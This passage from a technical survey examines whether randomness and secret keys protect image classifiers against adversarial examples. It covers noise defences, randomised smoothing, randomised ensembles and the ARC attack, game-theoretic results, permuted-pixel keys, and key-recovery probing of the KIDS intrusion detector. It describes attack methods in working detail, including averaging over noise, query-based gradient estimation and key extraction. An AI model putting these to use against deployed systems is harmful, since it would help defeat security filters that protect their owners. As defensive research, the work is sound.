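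*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about a later group of defences, finding that those without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition". *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reported results that fit this pattern for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. On 60 pages, adding Gaussian noise gave 39.6 per cent accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence. When the attacker averaged over two noise draws per step, accuracy on fresh draws dropped to 12.1 per cent. With JPEG compression, which is deterministic, accuracy fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent. With so few pages, the difference between 12.1 and 8.3 could easily be due to chance.

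### Training the network to tolerate the noise

A defender who wants to use strong noise usually has to retrain the network on noisy images, or it will err too often on ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defence. They call a network invariant to a random transformation t if the transformation never changes its label:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every x and every random draw

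Adding the transformation can make a difference to the defender or the attacker only on inputs where the network is not invariant to it.

Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple problem. Inputs are single numbers from two classes, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign of the number, and the attacker can shift the number by up to ε. The defence adds normally distributed noise with a mean of 1, so it also shifts the inputs. The defender can then correct for the shift, and finally take a vote over many noisy copies. Their formulas give these percentages for ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1:

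| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Share of these that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Noise, uncorrected | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise, corrected for the shift | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, corrected, with a vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

The middle column is what Gao and colleagues call robust accuracy. Adding noise raises it. Each step that repairs ordinary accuracy lowers it again, until the vote restores exactly the undefended classifier. But the last column shows that the noise never helped overall. The noise made the classifier mislabel many inputs before any attack, and the inputs it still labelled correctly were harder to attack. A defence can therefore have high robust accuracy and still label fewer attacked inputs correctly than no defence at all.

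The proof covers only this kind of problem, so Gao and colleagues also tested real networks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using BaRT with up to six random transformations per image. Retraining raised ordinary accuracy above 90 per cent, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100 per cent. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks were nearly impossible before retraining and much more effective afterwards. The noise still gave some protection after retraining, so improving accuracy need not remove all of the defence's benefit.

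Randomized Squeezing avoids retraining, so Gao and colleagues' argument implies that any protection it provides must come with additional errors on ordinary images, as it did in the published tests.

### Attackers who submit the same image again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* proves that fresh noise gives an attacker a new chance with every submission. Keane Lucas and colleagues also measured the effect using randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results into groups, and counted each group's majority label as one answer. For comparison, a deterministic version reused the same noise patterns for every answer.

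As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version's chance of getting every answer right fell below the deterministic version's constant accuracy. This happened even with votes of 100 copies, the number used in the original defence. The test images were not adversarially altered, so the experiment measured how often randomness alone eventually produces an error. An attacker who also altered the images could expect to succeed sooner.

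EV-CSA cannot measure this difference, because its 2020 rules allow only one attempt per starting image. For images with p = 0.05, the expected success rate in the game is 0.05 whether the defence draws its noise once or afresh for each query. But an attacker who can submit each image 25 times succeeds on about 72 per cent of them when the noise is fresh, and on only about 5 per cent when it is fixed.

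EV-CSA also ignores successful queries to the Classify oracle, but with a real upload filter, a picture that gets through is already published. The game could allow for repeated attempts by accepting up to k submissions per starting image and adding at most 1 to n for each image. Trivial variants would still not increase n further, and the expected success rate would be the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

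*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues instead that a fair test should judge a randomised defence by its average output over many draws, and should not call an attack successful until there are enough draws to estimate that average well. This test suits a classifier that averages many runs before it answers, but not Randomized Squeezing, which answers after one run.

Too few draws can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If an attacker tests 50 candidate images once each, and each succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the probability that at least one appears to work is 0.995. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns about such distorted estimates.

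### Whether the randomness does any of the work

Lucas and colleagues also attacked each of three published defences twice, once as designed and once with the noise fixed. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust when the vote used at least five copies. The results were nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks.

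The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This is meant to remove the attacker's alteration along with the noise. Accuracy under attack was 67 per cent with a single fixed noise pattern, 83 per cent when the defence alternated between two, and 88 per cent with fresh noise. Three alternating patterns did as well as fresh noise.

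Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the denoising. The remaining gap of 21 points is not small, but it is doubtful evidence that unpredictability helps. An attacker can average exactly over three known patterns, yet the attack did no better against them than against fresh noise. It may have performed poorly because the gradients changed from step to step. The later MEFA paper also casts doubt on the 88 per cent figure, since it reports that diffusion-based defences can lose much of their robustness under stronger attacks.

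Fixing the noise also makes a defence easier to examine, because an evaluator can exhaustively search a small slice of the space around an image and compare the result with what a gradient attack finds. Lucas and colleagues did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence already known to obscure gradients. Of the images that any of their methods had shown to be vulnerable, the exhaustive search found 95 per cent and a single run of the gradient attack found 63 per cent. On an undefended network, the figures were 98 and 92 per cent. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also supply a deterministic version for testing.

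### Limits on attempts and on time

Many systems limit the number of attempts, which helps against persistent attackers but not against an attacker who has the network and can use EOT on a private computer. The altered images that beat Xie and colleagues' defence worked ten times out of ten, so a single attempt would usually have been enough.

Sharad and colleagues also suggested a time limit, since stronger noise makes the attacker run more iterations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object to limiting an attacker's computing power artificially. They do not consider a defence that takes ten seconds to break more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. This objection holds unless the system itself imposes a deadline that prevents the attacker from preparing the image in advance.

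An attack can require considerable computation when the defence does. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a diffusion defence for recognising fake speech. Each draw in the attack required a complete run of the defence, so the computation grew quickly with the number of steps and draws. The paper left a rival defence out of its adaptive test because every evaluation needed three diffusion passes. Heavy computation can therefore also prevent evaluators from learning whether a defence works, and the owner has to run the same slow defence on every ordinary input.

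Attackers can also reduce the memory and computation they need. The MEFA paper describes a way to compute exact gradients through such defences without storing every intermediate result, which brings the memory needed within practical limits. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples built against one diffusion defence transferred to others. An attacker can therefore build examples against a defence whose gradients are easier to compute and use them against a more demanding one.

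### Noise against attackers who learn from queries

Randomness has its best experimental support against blackbox attackers who build their images by querying the target. Without the parameters, such an attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the classifier's scores for two nearby images. For a direction u and a small probe size h, the estimated slope is

[ L(x + hu) − L(x) ] / h

Suppose the true slope is 1 and h is 0.01, so the true difference in loss is 0.01. If the defence's noise gives each measured loss a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.028. The attacker then gets even the sign of the slope wrong 36 per cent of the time. The attacker would need dozens of repeated queries for one reliable comparison, and an attack involves many comparisons.

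Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this idea against eight query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that slight input noise neutralised most such attacks and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The noise can be much weaker than in Randomized Squeezing because it only has to mask the small differences that the attacker measures, not change the final label.

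An attacker can respond with larger probes. In the example, h = 0.1 raises the true difference to 0.1, and the sign is almost always right. But a larger probe estimates the slope less accurately if the slope changes over that distance. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed theoretically that the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probes, including when the attacker adapts. They therefore fine-tuned the network on noisy images so it could tolerate stronger noise. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the same fine-tuning would make the noise less useful against an attacker who has the network.

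A defender who only wants to mislead attackers who query the model can disturb the reported scores and leave the input unaltered. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that this keeps every label the same, whereas noise in the input can change the label of an ordinary image.

Repeated queries weaken the protection too. In the simulation from *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, an attacker increased its evasion rate by 16.7 per cent by discarding probes that received inconsistent answers. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations hinder attackers with few queries, but note that a blackbox attacker may be able to infer the transformation and average over it on its own computer. To prevent this, the defender would have to keep changing the range of transformations.

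## Whether a randomised classifier can beat every deterministic one

Several researchers have asked what randomness can achieve against the best possible attack, and not only against known ones. They treat the defence as a game with three moves:

1. The defender picks a set of deterministic classifiers and the probability of using each one.
2. The attacker, who knows the classifiers and the probabilities, alters the image within the budget ε.
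3. The defender draws one of the classifiers, which labels the image.

This attacker has unlimited computing power but does not know the outcome of the random draw. A network that adds noise to its input also fits the model, because each noise pattern gives a different deterministic classifier.

### Two classifiers and one image

Suppose classifiers A and B both label an image correctly. The budget allows one alteration that fools only A and another that fools only B. The table gives the probability of a wrong label.

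| Alteration | Always use A | Always use B | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools only A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fools only B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker's best result | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose one alteration fools only classifier A and another fools only classifier B. A defender who always uses the same classifier always loses, but one who picks A or B with equal probability loses half the time. Unequal probabilities are worse for the defender, since an attacker who knows that A is used with probability 0.7 will attack A and succeed 70% of the time. If a third alteration fools both classifiers, the attacker always succeeds and randomising doesn't help.

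Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, compare this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player loses if the opponent knows their choice in advance, so it is best to toss the coin.

This holds for a single attempt. With five attempts and a new draw each time, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.97.

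### When a mixture beats its best member

The usual measure in this work is the adversarial risk R(C), the probability of error on the worst permitted alteration, averaged over ordinary images.

Let M be a mixture that uses classifier Cᵢ with probability qᵢ. Against M, the attacker has to choose one alteration before the draw. If the attacker could see the draw first, they could choose a separate alteration for each classifier, and the risk would be the average of the members' risks. Seeing the draw can't make the attacker worse off, so

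R(M) ≤ Σ qᵢ R(Cᵢ)

The defender gains the difference between the two sides by hiding the draw. For a single image, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compute this gain as the probability of drawing a classifier that some alteration can fool, minus the highest probability that any single alteration fools the drawn classifier. In the example with A and B, the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A mixture of classifiers can have a lower risk than the average of its members and still have a higher risk than the best of them. Suppose that classifier A has a risk of 0.3 and classifier B a risk of 0.7, and that the defender picks one at random with equal probability. If hiding the pick from the attacker lowers the risk by 0.1, the mixture's risk is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the defender should use A alone.

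For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the exact condition. Let s be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same alteration. A mixture beats both members if and only if

s > |R(A) − R(B)|

In that case the even draw is best, and its risk is (R(A) + R(B) − s)/2. If both classifiers have a risk of 0.4 and s is 0.2, the mixture's risk is 0.3. If the condition fails, the defender does at least as well by always using the better classifier.

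They also prove a limit for larger mixtures. If the members' risks are R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ … ≤ R_m, no choice of probabilities brings the mixture's risk below the smallest of the values R_k/k. A mixture of four classifiers with a risk of 0.4 each could at best reach 0.1, and only if no alteration fooled two of them. Real networks fall well short of this because adversarial examples transfer between them.

### An attacker who pays for each alteration

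Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim for randomness in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that a mixture of classifiers can outperform any deterministic classifier in a two-class game that penalises the attacker for altering inputs. In one version, the attacker's score is the error rate minus λ times the share of inputs altered, with λ between 0 and 1. They justify the penalty as representing a limit on queries or the attacker's wish to avoid detection.

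The paper first shows that, with the penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. If the defender uses a classifier h₁, the attacker's best response is to move every correctly labelled input within ε of the boundary to the other side. The defender's best response to that attack is a second classifier, h₂, which swaps the labels in the two strips beside the boundary. The original attack is then no longer the best response, so the attacker changes it. Without the penalty, the game can have a pure Nash equilibrium. In an example with two bell-shaped classes, the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

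Instability alone does not rule out a best deterministic classifier, because the defender moves first and the attacker only responds. The second theorem goes further. For any h₁, using h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise strictly lowers the attacker's best score, provided that α lies between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the attacker's best score on inputs that h₁ labels correctly is:

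| Distance from the boundary | h₁, with penalty | Mixture, with penalty | h₁, no penalty | Mixture, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ε | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Between ε and 2ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The second row shows why the condition on α is needed. The attacker can push these inputs into a strip where h₂ is wrong, but this gains only 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 0.2. Without the penalty, the attack is worthwhile, and the mixture helps only if more inputs lie in the first strip than in the second. A good classifier usually has its boundary where inputs are sparse, so the opposite is more likely. The theorem therefore has little bearing on EV-CSA, where the attacker faces no penalty for altering an image.

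*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem, in which people change their own data to get a favourable decision. It gives sufficient conditions for the best randomised classifier to beat the best deterministic one. It also notes that existing regulations may limit the use of random decisions in some fields.

### Replacing the draw with a threshold

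If there are two classes and no penalty, then for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this by thresholding the randomised classifier's probabilities. If h(x) is the probability that it outputs class 1, the deterministic version outputs class 1 whenever h(x) > α, where α is the threshold.

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the attacker can raise h to 0.6 on every class 0 input and lower it to 0.4 on every class 1 input. The randomised classifier then has a risk of 0.6. The deterministic versions have the following risks.

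| Threshold α | Altered inputs of class 0 | Altered inputs of class 1 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | All wrong | All correct | 0.5 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | All wrong | All wrong | 1 |
| Above 0.6 | All correct | All wrong | 0.5 |

Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as for the randomised classifier. At least one threshold must have a risk no higher than this average, and here most have a lower one. The argument works because, with two classes, the attacker can only push h up or down, and the alteration that pushes it furthest is the worst one for every threshold. The example also shows that a majority vote (threshold 0.5) can be the wrong choice.

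The deterministic version may be more complicated than the classifiers in the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct a small problem in which no classifier with a straight boundary has a risk below 1/3, while an even mixture of two such classifiers achieves 1/4. Applying a threshold to this mixture gives a rule that outputs class 1 either when at least one member does or only when both do. The risks of these two rules average 1/4, so at least one of them has a risk of 1/4 or less, but neither generally has a straight boundary. The mixture therefore beats every deterministic classifier with a straight boundary, but not every deterministic classifier. If the original family contains all such "either" and "both" combinations of its members, mixing a finite number of them gives no advantage.

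For a network that adds noise to its input, the deterministic version chooses the label based on the share of all noise patterns that lead to class 1. Nobody can compute this share exactly, but the owner can estimate it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general method for removing the randomness from such classifiers while keeping their performance. Lowering the average error under attack is therefore not a fundamental reason to randomise a two-class task such as malware detection. Randomised classifiers can still need less computation, since they run one network once.

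### Three classes

The threshold argument fails with more than two classes. One example has three equally common images, one each of a cat, a dog and a fox. For each pair, one blended picture lies within the budget of both originals, but no picture lies within the budget of all three.

A deterministic classifier must give each blend one label. The cat is safe only if both of its blends are labelled "cat", and then neither the dog nor the fox is safe. At most one of the three images can therefore be safe, so the risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can label each blend as either of its two animals with probability 0.5. An attack on any image then succeeds with probability 0.5, so the risk is 1/2. This triangle can't occur with only two classes, because two of the three images would share a class and their blend would cause no conflict.

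Randomness therefore gives an advantage here, even over deterministic classifiers of unlimited complexity. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several data distributions where randomness significantly reduces the lowest possible risk. It also identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help. The analysis covers distributions over separate points, so whether photographs meet these conditions at realistic budgets remains an empirical question.

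### Mixtures that looked stronger than they were

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first adversarially and the second on adversarial examples against the first, and the mixture used the first with probability 0.8. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, they reported an accuracy of 55 per cent under attack, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training alone. Their attack used both networks and the exact probabilities to follow the gradient of the average loss.

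Attacking the average loss works well against noise, but it can fail against a mixture of a few very different networks. Suppose an alteration consists of two numbers and has an L2 budget of 1. Network A fails if the first number reaches 0.8, and network B fails if the second does. The average loss rises equally in both directions, so this attack moves diagonally and stops at (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither network. An attacker who ignored B and chose (1, 0) would succeed half the time.

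Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that this weakness affects mixtures of linear classifiers in general. They designed a replacement attack, ARC, which takes the networks one at a time, searches for a small step that fools the current network, and keeps the step if the probability of a correct label does not rise. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack for mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method. The L∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

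| Network and dataset | Single network | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The apparent gain of 10 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 5. Giving the old attack ten random starting points did not make it stronger. On the first mixture in the table, accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 62.95 per cent. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and attacked with ARC, accuracy was always highest when the defender used only the first network.

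Their later theorem explains why. The attacker could fool the second network on almost every image, so that network's risk was 1. The first ResNet-20 had a risk of about 0.54, a difference of 0.46. The mixture would help only if, on more than 84 per cent of the images where the first network was vulnerable, no single perturbation could fool both networks. This is very unlikely when adversarial examples transfer between them.

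Mixtures can work if all their members are robust. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained each new network on adversarial examples crafted against the whole mixture so far. With four ResNet-18 networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack rose from 48.72 to 52.13 per cent. A deterministic ensemble of four networks, trained by another method, reached 52.15 per cent, so the random draw added no robustness in this comparison. The ensemble needed four times the computation for each image, however, because it combined the outputs of all four networks.

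### Averaging the noise out

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the image, but it stabilises the label with a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines the smoothed classifier g(x) as the class that a base network most often outputs when every pixel of x receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. g is still deterministic, because the most frequent class under a fixed noise distribution depends only on x.

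If the base network outputs the top class with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also give a larger radius that uses the probability of the second most likely class.

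The proof looks for the base network that would be most fragile given p. This turns out to be one with a straight boundary at right angles to the alteration. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. An alteration of length d moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary, and the share on the correct side falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

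The share stays above 1/2 as long as d is smaller than R. In the example, an alteration of length 0.4 can lower the share from 0.9 to about 0.68, but no further. A classifier that answers after a single noisy run, as Randomized Squeezing does, could then be wrong about 32 per cent of the time, while the smoothed classifier would still be right.

The guarantee covers every alteration shorter than R, so these alterations fail even if the attacker knows the network, the noise distribution and the certificate. Training the base network on noisy images strengthens the defence by raising p, which increases the radius. According to Gao and colleagues, the same training removes much of the protection provided by defences that rely on noise to disrupt the attack.

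The certified distances are small. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019, when no other certified defence had worked on full-size images from that collection:

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of about 25 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 100 pixels. Later work has extended the method to other kinds of input. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), for example, covers inputs that combine continuous parts, such as images, with discrete parts, such as text.

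Since nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent. To label an image without certifying it, they used as few as 100 copies and let the classifier abstain when the vote was too close. It abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain often by using an alteration just inside the radius to bring the vote close to a tie.

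Hidden random values also play a small role in sampling. The error bounds assume that the noise is independent of the image, so they apply only if the 100 noise patterns stay hidden from the attacker until the altered image arrives. Even with the patterns hidden, the vote makes most labels predictable.

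## Classifiers with a fixed secret key

The defences described so far draw new random values for every query. A designer can instead draw one random value, the key, when building the classifier and use it for every input, which makes the classifier deterministic. An attacker without the key does not know which classifier the designer built, but can learn more about it from each answer they see.

### Uncertainty about the key

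Let C_K be the classifier built with key K, and suppose that the attacker knows how the defender draws K but not the result. For an altered image x′ made without the key, the success probability is

p = Pr_K[ C_K(x′) ≠ y ]

Here, p is the share of possible keys on which the attack works. Before the first query, the outcome is exactly as unpredictable as it would be with fresh noise and the same p. But because the key is fixed, one query to EV-CSA's Classify oracle is enough to determine whether x′ works.

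The key can still make successful samples hard to find. Suppose an attacker prepares 25 alterations of one image, each of which works on 10 per cent of keys. If these successes are independent, at least one alteration works with probability 0.93, and the attacker can reuse it until the key changes. If all 25 work on the same keys, the probability is still only 0.1. The attacker therefore does best with varied alterations, such as ones built against several substitute models.

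A classifier's owner can also give each copy its own key. If the copies run in cars, an altered road sign that works on 10 per cent of keys will fool only about 10 per cent of the cars that pass it. If all the cars share one key, an attacker who owns one of them can find out whether the sign will fool the rest.

### Shuffled pixels

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a defence of this kind and tested its simplest form, in which the key is a random reordering of the pixels. The owner draws one permutation, applies it to all the training images and trains an ordinary network on the results. The classifier then applies the same permutation to each image it receives. A shuffled digit looks like scattered dots to a person, but the network can learn to classify it because every image is shuffled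 the same way.

Their attacker knows the architecture, the training data and the test data, and can see the classifier's output for any input, but does not know the key. They call this a gray-box attacker. The term also fits EV-CSA, because the key already exists when the attack begins. The tests used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale images of clothing. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels.

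| Dataset and attack | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, attacked | Keyed network, unaltered | Keyed network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 3.00 | 8.64 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L0 | 1.00 | 100.00 | 3.00 | 14.53 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 1.00 | 99.99 | 3.00 | 12.24 |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 1.00 | 92.10 | 1.40 | 18.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 7.50 | 100.00 | 11.50 | 12.12 |
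| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L0 | 7.50 | 100.00 | 11.50 | 13.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 7.50 | 99.90 | 11.50 | 12.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fast gradient sign | 8.60 | 60.60 | 11.20 | 27.50 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attacks raised the keyed network's error by at most two points over its error on unaltered images. The cruder fast gradient sign method was more effective than the Carlini-Wagner attacks against the keyed network on both datasets, probably because a Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the smallest distortion that fools the network it was built on, leaving little margin for fooling a different one.

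Neither attack used the classifier's answers, although the stated rules allowed the attacker to see them. The figures therefore estimate p for images made without queries. Taran and colleagues left gradient-free attacks to future work.

Being able to query the classifier would help an attacker a good deal. If it reports a score for each class, the attacker can submit an MNIST image unchanged, then submit it 784 more times, each time with a different pixel made slightly brighter. These 785 queries give an estimate of the whole gradient in the original pixel order, so the attacker doesn't need to learn the permutation. The estimate depends on small differences between scores, which fresh noise would blur but a fixed key leaves exact. If the classifier reports only labels, the attacker can still use them to train a substitute model.

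The number of possible keys doesn't determine p, just as the number of noise patterns didn't. Taran and colleagues argued that guessing the key is infeasible because it is as long as the input, and there are more than 10¹⁹³⁰ ways to order 784 pixels. But pixel order makes no difference to a network whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, with all the starting weights drawn from the same distribution. Training it on shuffled images gives the same kind of classifier as training it on ordinary images with different random starting weights, so an attacker could ignore the permutation.

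The networks in the experiment were convolutional. They combine neighbouring pixels, so shuffling the pixels changes what they learn. How much protection this gives has to be measured.

They also required the key to contain at least as much randomness as the input and never to be reused for another application. These requirements resemble those of the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable if each key encrypts only one message. But the classifier uses the same key for every image, so the pad's guarantee does not apply.

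### Hiding which network answers

If a secret key changes a network no more than a different random initialization would, its value depends on how well adversarial examples transfer between networks that differ only in initialization. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) measured this transfer in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They trained a pool of networks on the same data from different initializations, gave the attacker complete knowledge of one, and classified inputs with another picked at random. The pool stays fixed and secret, but the network is drawn anew each time. In a variant that required less training, they trained a single network and classified inputs with a copy that had a little Gaussian noise added to its weights.

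The attack was a targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with an adjustable confidence, the margin by which the attacked network must score the target label above all others. The table gives percentage accuracy on the altered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy without an attack was about 84%.

| Confidence | Mean L2 distortion | Network known to the attacker | Random network from a pool of 10 | Vote of all 10 | Network with weight noise |
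|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 87.3 | 69.7 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 84.5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.0 | 72.9 | 79.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.153 | 0.1 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 7.1 |

At zero confidence, the altered image barely crosses the known network's boundary, so almost any change to the network makes the attack fail. Adding noise to the weights stopped protecting the network once the attacker accepted about 50 per cent more distortion. A separately trained network was much harder to fool, though its accuracy still fell by about a quarter when the distortion more than tripled. On MNIST, the accuracy of the pool of ten fell from 96.4 per cent at zero confidence to 52.9 per cent at a confidence of 20.

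A pool of 20 networks scored 70.8 per cent at a confidence of 5, lower than the pool of ten, with a standard deviation of 23.6 over ten repetitions. Nine repetitions at 78.7 per cent and one at zero would produce exactly this mean and standard deviation. Apparently the secret failed in one repetition because the defender picked the network that the attacker had.

The attacker in the main tests knew one network and did nothing to make the images work on others. Zhou and colleagues also considered attackers who use query answers to train their own networks, and argued that the defender could always train further networks that differ from the attacker's. In their test with larger groups, however, the defense weakened against stronger attacks. They attacked the vote of ten networks from a pool of 100 and classified the resulting images by the vote of another random ten. The defense worked when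 the attack's confidence was set to zero, but became less effective as the confidence rose, especially from 10 upwards. An image that fools ten networks at once by a wide margin has a higher p over networks the attacker has never seen. It also needs more distortion, which was noticeable at those confidence levels.

Their L∞ tests are less informative because the attack was weak. With a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the undefended network kept 43.5 per cent accuracy even though the attacker had full knowledge of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reduced the accuracy of Dhillon and colleagues' randomised defence to zero at almost the same budget. The random choice from a pool of ten kept 71.7 per cent accuracy, but this does not show how it would do against an attack that defeats the undefended network.

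### Which secrets a defender may keep

Carlini and colleagues stated two conditions that a defender's secret should generally meet:

- It must be easy to replace, so that an efficient procedure can produce a new secret if the old one leaks.
- It must be impossible to extract, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

They gave a counterexample to the second condition. Suppose a defence adds a fixed, secret random vector to the network's output. An attacker who can work out the original output can subtract it from the classifier's output to recover the secret vector.

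Noise drawn for each query meets both conditions, because the classifier replaces it every time and, with a sound pseudorandom generator, old values can't be used to predict later ones. Randomized Squeezing met both conditions, but whitebox attacks still defeated it. The conditions therefore determine only which secrets an evaluation may hide from the attacker, not whether the defense is robust.

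Taran and colleagues' permutation is harder to replace than a MAC key and easier to extract. The owner can draw a new permutation instantly but must then retrain the network, whereas a bank can change a MAC key without rebuilding anything. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who could see the shuffled image would easily discover the key. Two well-chosen images would be enough, because with 256 brightness levels they can give each of the 784 pixels a unique pair of values, and the attacker can then look up where each pair went. Taran and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier runs on protected servers or special chips.

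Labels also reveal something about the key. If an alteration works on 10 per cent of keys and the attacker sees it succeed, the attacker can rule out the other 90 per cent. This gives only about 3.3 bits of a key that is more than 6,400 bits long. But the attacker in an evasion game wants a wrong label, and has just found an image that produces one every time. Keeping the key unrecoverable is necessary for such a defence but far from sufficient, just as a MAC can be forgeable even if nobody can compute its key.

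### Detectors that gave away their keys

Designers of intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for attacks, had tried secret keys some years earlier. KIDS, a keyed intrusion detection system presented in 2010, learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs too much from it. Its key determines which byte values separate words. Both the learned model and the anomaly score depend on the key, so an attacker was not supposed to be able to predict which traffic would pass.

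Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that an attacker who can send probes and observe the response can recover KIDS's secret key in a few queries. They demonstrated this in two settings with different attackers and concluded that KIDS lacked the security its designers had claimed.

A simplified detector shows how a plain "accept" or "reject" can leak so much. Suppose that the detector cuts traffic into words at the secret separators and rejects it if it contains an unfamiliar word. The attacker knows two words that are common in normal traffic and wants to know whether a certain byte is a separator:

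1. The attacker joins the two words with that byte and sends the result.
2. If the byte is a separator, the detector finds two familiar words and accepts.
3. If it is not, the detector finds one long unfamiliar word and rejects.

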